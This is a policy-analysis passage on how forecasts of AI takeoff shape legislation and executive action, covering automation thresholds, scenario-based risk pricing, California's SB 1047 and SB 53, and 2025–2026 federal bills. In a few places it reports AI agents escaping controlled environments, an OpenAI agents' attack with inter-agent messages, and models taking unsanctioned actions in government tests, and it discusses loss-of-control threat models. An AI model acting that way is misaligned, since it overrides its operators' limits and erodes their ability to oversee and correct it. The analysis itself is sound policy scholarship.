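A government can decide in advance which observations should make it reconsider its plans, instead of acting on a forecast. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that plans that assume a late arrival of AGI would need revision once AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research.

The indicator needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Suppose a research project has 100 tasks and AI does the 60 shortest, which would have taken people a fifth of the project's total time. AI has passed the threshold if work is measured by number of tasks, but it has automated only 20 percent of the work if measured by time. Likewise, AI that writes almost all of a company's code may still do less than half of its research.

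The 50 percent threshold has a fairly clear meaning if work is measured by the time it takes. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research could go at most twice as fast. At 90 percent, it could go up to ten times as fast. The 50 percent threshold would therefore give some warning before the most extreme acceleration, though perhaps not much if automation was spreading quickly. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation doesn't guarantee faster progress, because companies may need it just to keep up their current pace.

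The companies would have to do most of the measuring, since they hold the records of who or what did each task. If new rules took effect at 50 percent, they would have a reason to report 49, so an outside group would need to check the figures, as METR did when it studied Anthropic's pace of development. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly in the late 2020s, so a government might ask for quarterly reports.

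Suppose a company then reports 55 percent. A government agency could have 30 days to verify the figure. If the figure proved correct, the agency would stop assuming a late arrival in its plans, tell Congress, and test the company's most capable models before the company used them for further research. A mandatory slowdown would need a separate decision, because passing 50 percent doesn't show that the systems are dangerous.

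Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They say AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. They infer that people can't easily choose thresholds in advance or agree on what they mean. But it could equally show that governments ignore milestones when they haven't committed to act on them. Requiring a review when AI reaches a milestone, while leaving the response to policymakers' discretion, would partly avoid both problems.

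### Pricing imagined disasters

A trigger only works for a danger that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments or insurers systematically imagine AI disasters and then estimate their cost. The idea comes from terrorism insurance. Under a US federal program, insurers had to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

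For AI, one team would write a scenario in similar detail. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and the losses, and revise those estimates after real incidents. The team would combine the results, publish them with the scenario, and start again with a new one. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A story this specific shows where someone could have intervened, for instance by detecting suspicious requests to the AI system or monitoring laboratories.

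Underwriters calculate a disaster's expected annual loss by multiplying how often they expect it to happen by its average damage. An attack they expect once in 200 years, with losses of $400 billion, adds $2 billion a year. An analyst with only a 25 percent chance of thinking of the attack would, on average, count $0.5 billion of that.

In this basic model, speculation improves the estimates largely because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors average out to zero, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Carpenter and colleagues consider this problem separately and find that one exaggerated scenario could be enough to make a regulator ban or delay AI, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it. They separate the writers from the underwriters so that someone who didn't invent the story can judge it skeptically. This could reduce the tendency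 to overestimate how probable detailed stories are, but the underwriters would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from either.

The precedent is also weaker than it looks. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked what the bomb would cost them, which they could work out from their policies and a map, but not how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues' method also requires estimating likelihood, which is harder, and judgments of that kind varied widely in the 2022 tournament. The method seems most useful for damage that is large but limited, where the losses are easier to estimate and a cheap safeguard may be obvious. No insurer can put a meaningful price on extinction. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to adopt the strictest possible rules just because the scenario in an exercise ended with the world's destruction.

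### Resilience and harms that have already happened

Some critics want governments to spend little time on hypothetical AI disasters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". It also reports that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. Regulators can test a rule against these problems by counting victims and seeing whether the number falls, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

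For larger dangers, critics can point to resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of damage. Better disease surveillance would help against a natural pandemic as well as an engineered one. The Mexican water utility that changed its default passwords stopped an attacker who was using AI, and the change would probably have stopped an attacker without AI too. Both measures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible.

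Restrictions based on a forecast can also do damage. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favor large companies over startups, barriers to open-source development, and limits on AI tools that people could use for defense. These harms tend to get less attention than a vivid catastrophe because nobody can see the research that a rule prevented. A full assessment of a restriction would weigh these harms against the lives it might save.

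But waiting for harm works better for some dangers than for others. Governments can observe job losses as they happen, but Sarma and colleagues say that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining could take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that started after the layoffs would be too late for many workers. For biological weapons, they argue that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before anyone can buy it. Testers therefore need access before release. If a company publishes such a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

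Resilience also protects less well against loss of control than against accidents or crime. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack because the attacker eventually stops or staff shut it out, whereas a superintelligent system might keep finding new weaknesses and interfere with the repairs. Measures against loss of control therefore have to be in place before the harm occurs, so lawmakers have to judge them without having seen that harm. A rough argument that the danger is possible may be enough to justify inexpensive measures, such as testing and incident reports. A long halt to AI development would need much stronger evidence that the danger is substantial and that the halt would reduce it.

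## Bills and decisions traced to forecasts

Few lawmakers say which forecast persuaded them, if any did, so researchers have to infer a forecast's influence from documents and dates. Four questions help:

- Does the bill, speech or veto cite the forecast or repeat its content?
- Does the person who made the decision credit the forecast?
- Did that person encounter the forecast before settling on the policy?
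- Would a rival cause, such as an election or a belief the person already held, explain the decision without it?

A citation alone is weak evidence that a forecast influenced a decision, because staff often look for supporting quotations after a member has chosen a policy. A politician publicly crediting the forecast is better evidence, though politicians may credit whatever source sounds most respectable. Dates can rule out a forecast's influence but can't prove it. Other possible causes are the hardest to check, and nearly every case since 2024 has at least one.

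### Vice President Vance and *AI 2027*

Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about dangerous AI for *The New York Times* on May 15, 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). He then raised AI with the vice president in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), released six days later. Vance said he hadn't heard the Kokotajlo episode but had read Kokotajlo's paper. He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo had published the month before.

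This is unusually good evidence that a takeoff forecast reached a senior official, but Vance announced no decision, so it doesn't show that the forecast changed one. He gave a noncommittal answer about a pause and pointed out that cash machines hadn't eliminated bank tellers. He also thought the Catholic Church was better placed than the American government to offer moral leadership on AI.

His policy also predated the scenario. In February 2025, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". *AI 2027* may have made him think harder about losing control of AI, but everything he told Douthat was consistent with what he had said in Paris.

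### "Situational Awareness" and a Manhattan Project for AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He extended existing trends to argue that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. The computing power behind the leading models was roughly tripling each year, and better algorithms contributed roughly another threefold gain. Together they produced about a tenfold improvement each year, or 10,000-fold in four years, before counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents. He thought that once AI could do AI research, it might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He predicted that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

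In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report. The proposal strikingly resembles the one in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which was published five months earlier, so the timing is consistent with influence.

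But the recommendation doesn't mention Aschenbrenner or give a year for AGI. The commission's job is to look for Chinese threats to American security, so it had a reason to recommend a race without reading him. The economist Samuel Hammond had also already made the comparison in May 2023, when he called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Aschenbrenner's influence is therefore plausible but unproven, and it would take a commissioner's account or a draft with notes to settle the matter.

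The case also shows that people who agree on a forecast date can want different policies. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, and both thought AI might transform AI research in 2027. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its laboratories and stay well ahead of China, while Kokotajlo asked the Senate to cut the computing power that American companies use for AI research.

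They disagree about two questions that no timeline can settle: whether the country that builds superintelligence first would control it, and whether China would slow down if the United States did. Depending on the answers, the same early date is a reason either to hurry or to stop. Aschenbrenner also worried about control, and he thought a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. On that view, a country races now so that it can slow down later, which works only if it recognizes when to do so and its lead is still large enough.

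### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, was an early attempt to turn warnings of catastrophe into law. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

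The warnings' influence on this bill is easy to trace. In California, a bill's official sponsors are outside groups that back it and often help write it. One of this bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction a year earlier. But the case for the bill didn't depend on predicting when superintelligence would arrive, because supporters could argue that a model might help with a biological weapon long before it could take over the world.

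Opponents attacked the forecasts directly. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom publicly drew the same distinction shortly before vetoing the bill on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many technology companies and several prominent Democrats in Congress had lobbied against the bill. The veto is poor evidence that Newsom disbelieved the warnings, because the state's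 economic interest would explain it just as well.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they reported that they were uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks were right, but that inaction would have very serious consequences if those warnings were correct. They recommended transparency. Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and his office said the law built on their report. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It covers catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control, but drops the vetoed bill's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown capability.

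Among the cases from 2024 and 2025, SB 53 has the best-documented link to forecasts. An official document discussed the extreme forecasts without endorsing them, but still treated them as a reason to act, and the governor then credited the document. He may have had another reason to sign the bill, however. Several companies already published safety frameworks like those the bill requires, and Anthropic endorsed it, so signing it was politically much easier than signing SB 1047 would have been.

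### Federal bills before the summer of 2026

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and fine companies that don't take part at least $1 million a day.

The bill describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", though it names no forecaster and gives no date. It defines superintelligence as AI that works on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. The department would have to report on whether the systems it tested could automate AI development. It would also have to draw up options, "including potential nationalization", in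 case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

This research assignment covers what a takeoff forecast would predict. The senators didn't have to agree on when superintelligence would arrive, because part of the program's job was to find out. Blumenthal had wanted a federal regulator since 2023, so the forecasts probably affected what the program would test for more than they affected his support for a regulator.

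The bill also uses the forecasters' term "loss of control" more broadly than they usually do. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. A chatbot that ignores a request to answer in French would qualify. Forecasters usually mean that people permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI. A count of incidents under the bill's definition could therefore rise into the thousands without showing that a takeover was any closer.

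Sanders cited forecasts much more openly. In February he told the Senate that AI and robotics were the start of the most profound technological revolution in world history (Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month later he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Its findings quote Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. They also quote Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months".

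This bill cites forecasts more directly than any other federal bill discussed here from before the summer of 2026, but it leaves out some of what makes a forecast useful. It doesn't give the date of Suleyman's statement, so readers can't tell when his 18 months end, and Hinton's probability has no time limit.

The rest of the bill suggests that Sanders chose these quotations because they fit his existing politics. He had campaigned against billionaires for decades, and the bill's findings give the net worth of Musk, Bezos, Gates, Ellison and Zuckerberg to the nearest billion or closer. Most of the predictions he quoted were about replacing workers, and to end the moratorium, Congress would have to ensure that data centers created union jobs and didn't raise electricity bills. The bill clearly uses the forecasts, but his politics would explain most of it without them.

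### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his next bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence and noted that OpenAI released its newest model the same day. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

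The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The September 3 summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording might already have covered products companies were selling. The statement at introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows the definition to AI that exceeds people across most domains. Both versions also include any system that has the ability to disempower humanity, regardless of its other abilities. Neither version specifies whether AI has to outperform an average person or the best expert, and the ban could take effect years earlier under the first reading.

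The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI, which it defines by the computing used in training. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and lets the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust it every year. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold is ten times higher. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the House bill would cover models as capable as those of early 2023.

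A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year companies need only a third as much computing for the same result. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later and fall outside the definition. The annual adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it can't be made until someone holds the office responsible for it.

During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Taken literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a system to remove a dangerous behavior. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, so a president could extend it indefinitely by leaving a few posts empty.

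People who recklessly broke certain provisions would face up to 20 years in prison, and others would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

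Common Dreams reported that the bill came in response to the companies' security lapses. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, supports this. It describes the OpenAI agents' attack at length, quotes the agents' messages to one another, and says the bill "addresses these recent events". It also cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if it became unsafe. It gives no date for superintelligence and no probability of extinction.

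But the main ideas are older than the incidents. Sanders's March bill had already quoted the Future of Life Institute's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The September summary covers AI that exhibits "or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance, a phrase that also appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. Coxon posted his resignation thread five days after the announcement, so the thread can't have caused the bill, although it helped draw attention to it.

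The statement introducing the bill relied more on forecasts. Sanders said scientists had been clear that AI was an existential threat, and Casar said the bill would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Halting automated AI research addresses takeoff itself. Employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". No single forecast explains the bill, but the sponsors probably took their remedy from the warnings and used the incidents as an occasion to propose it.

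The midterm election somewhat improved the legislation's prospects. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. Both bills were still in committee, and they expire with the old Congress in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If a new version passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

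### A committee for AI

Several senators proposed a less drastic step, a committee that deals only with AI. Gallego asked the Senate's leaders for one on September 9, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for one too on September 24. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" because it affects national security, energy, finance, biotechnology and jobs, each of which has its own committee.

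Luján's letter is more explicit than most about how he weighed his evidence. He cited the July break-ins and British government tests in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and wrote that the incidents made it clear "that this is no longer a theoretical concern", according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He also thought the researchers' warnings deserved serious examination, but said Congress shouldn't assume every prediction would prove correct. By his account, the incidents mattered more than the forecasts, which he treated as a subject for the committee to investigate.

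John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea after the election. He withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader and asked both candidates for a "day one plan" on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Van Hollen, one of the candidates, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted to see the specifics, and Sanders didn't immediately endorse it. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Wyden and Sanders both expected to chair committees in January, and chairs seldom like to give up jurisdiction. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers still hadn't decided.

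The clearest argument from a takeoff forecast comes from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee of both chambers because of the danger of automated AI research, the step that most forecasters consider decisive. The center calls the potential threat "significant and time-sensitive enough" for Congress to act decisively.

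A committee's powers and speed matter more if AI could soon surpass human researchers. Select committees often can't send bills to the floor. The House created one on global warming in 2007 that could only hold hearings and make recommendations, and the next majority abolished it four years later. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946, could write legislation and oversaw nuclear policy for three decades. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will likely surpass human researchers during 2027, a study committee that starts hiring in January could still be holding its first hearings when that happens. The committee would have time to become expert if their forecast is ten years too early.

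So far, no one with the power to create the committee has credited the center's argument. Democrats also had reasons unrelated to automated research for wanting a committee. Hindustan Times reported that House Democrats were discussing the idea in early September. Hickenlooper described the next two years as an "audition" for the presidential election.

### Reasons for rejecting the warnings

Trump's main argument is competition. He regards AI as critical to America's position in the world and as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a related argument in 2025 for a proposed ban on state AI laws, saying that 50 different sets of rules would have consequences for national security. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana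 Republican, likewise warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork" of state laws.

People who accept the forecasts can still make this argument. If AI can multiply the pace of research within a few years, a country that pauses for one year could fall much further behind than it would in an ordinary industry. An American law also binds only companies that the United States can reach. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls to deal with this, and Sanders's March bill would have blocked exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. But an agreement with China would take time to negotiate, and each side would need a way to check that the other wasn't training a large model in secret. Until then, the pause would be one-sided. A supporter can answer that a one-sided pause is still better than losing control of AI, but that depends on how likely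 the loss of control is, which the two sides dispute.

Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) adds the benefits that would be lost by slowing AI. The center, part of the think tank Robert Atkinson founded, sees a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to constrain AI companies. It prefers a coalition of pragmatists from both parties who would speed up the use of AI and strengthen American leadership. If AI leads to better medicines, a delay of several years would mean more deaths. Those deaths are also a forecast, and as with an AI takeover, nobody can name the victims in advance.

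Other critics say the warnings are political, a suspicion that Cruz had helped spread about Coxon. Some evidence points to an organized network, though not to a secret plot. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much of the research on existential risk, was paying through another group for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Industry pays for far more lobbyists. But the same donor may fund the jobs of both the fellow who drafts a bill and the researcher who testifies for it, and a member of Congress who thinks the two are independent will overestimate how widely experts agree.

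Some critics say the warnings serve the AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. Licensing could favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that startups can't. The charge would also explain why executives who say their product might kill everyone keep building it, although many of them answer that somebody less careful would build it if they stopped. It doesn't explain the Sanders bill well, because few companies would lobby for a law that could dissolve them.

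As with von der Leyen's sources, a motive for giving a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. The test for tracing influence doesn't show that a forecast is false either, since a forecast can be correct even if a lawmaker acted on it because a lobbyist supplied it.

Trump chose voluntary measures instead of legislation. In June he signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord does not rule out later regulation.

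The accord has advantages. The companies signed it about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, while Congress had not passed a law in the three years since its first hearings. The signatories can change its methods as the technology changes, and it does not lead any of them to challenge the audits in court. Someone who expects automated research by 2028 might reasonably prefer a weak agreement now to a strong law in 2029.

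The voluntary accord is weak because a company can leave when keeping its promise puts it at a disadvantage, which is likely to be when a rival is about to overtake it. Sanders's office argues that the companies had already broken earlier pledges to pause. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If she is right, auditors will need more access each year, and under a voluntary accord the companies decide how much to give. The accord is hard to trace to a forecast because it followed the July attack, Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay, any of which could explain it.

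### Did forecasts or incidents move Congress?

The summer's incidents can't have caused proposals that lawmakers made before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026.

| Date | Proposal | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program | AI is approaching human-level ability |
| March 2026 | Sanders's data center moratorium | Forecasts of job losses and extinction, statements by company heads |
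| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Present threats to security and jobs, competition with China |
| September 3, 2026 | Sanders and Casar's ban and pause | The summer's incidents, broken promises |
| September 24, 2026 | Luján's select committee | The incidents, with the warnings as a matter to examine |
| Late 2026 | Center for American Progress's joint committee | Automated AI research |

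The moderate June draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed $100 million a year for the federal center that evaluates AI. They also wanted large developers to report critical safety incidents, and they would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models. Congress was therefore discussing tests, incident reports and even superintelligence before the July attack. The Associated Press reported that Crane had also raised the possibility of humanity's destruction at the House roundtable in April.

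More lawmakers got involved after the attack, but the ideas changed less. By September 9, dozens were promoting proposals, Hindustan Times reported. Khanna, who had asked about outside safety checks in 2025, now called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. With Cruz's encouragement, Klobuchar was working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up existing bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

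We can't tell from the timing which event recruited them. The surge came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only a day after Coxon's thread, which makes the warning seem the likelier cause. But Congress is normally away in August, so a surge that began with the attack would also have become visible in September. The election was two months off, and possible presidential candidates were rushing out AI plans. In December, two hearings with Jensen Huang about whether powerful chips could have ended up in China, an issue unrelated to any forecast of takeoff, added to the pressure for new laws.

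The content of the proposals is more informative. According to the Associated Press, the leading ideas in Congress in December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch". A member who had read about the July attack but never heard of takeoff could support all five. Limits on automated research, which make much more sense to someone persuaded by the forecasts, appear in Casar's account of his bill but not in this list. This suggests that forecasts persuaded a small group early on, and that the incidents, the election or both did more to win over the rest.

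The forecasts and the July attack aren't fully separate causes. In 2020 Russian hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to break into several US government departments, and nobody proposed to ban advanced software. Without years of warnings about rogue AI, lawmakers might have treated the July attack as another computer crime by a careless company. The forecasts gave them a reason to see it as an early sign of something worse. The attack also made the forecasts easier to believe, as some of the message tests in August had suggested.

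Dated drafts could help show whether forecasts or incidents prompted a bill. The Senate's drafting office stamped the copy of Sanders's March bill at 6:11 p.m. on March 24. If a similar draft of the superintelligence ban exists from before July 21, the incidents didn't prompt it. For the other sponsors, researchers could check who had spoken publicly about losing control of AI before that date and who started only afterward. They could then ask the staff of those who started afterward what the member had read, ideally while the staff still remember.

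Researchers could test how the July attack and a takeoff forecast jointly affect support for legislation by randomly giving legislative staff a memo describing the attack, the forecast, both or neither, then asking which measures they would recommend to their member. If the attack alone produced as much support for limits on automated research as the two together, the forecast would have added little. If support rose only among staff who read about both, researchers could not credit either one alone by counting bills before and after July.
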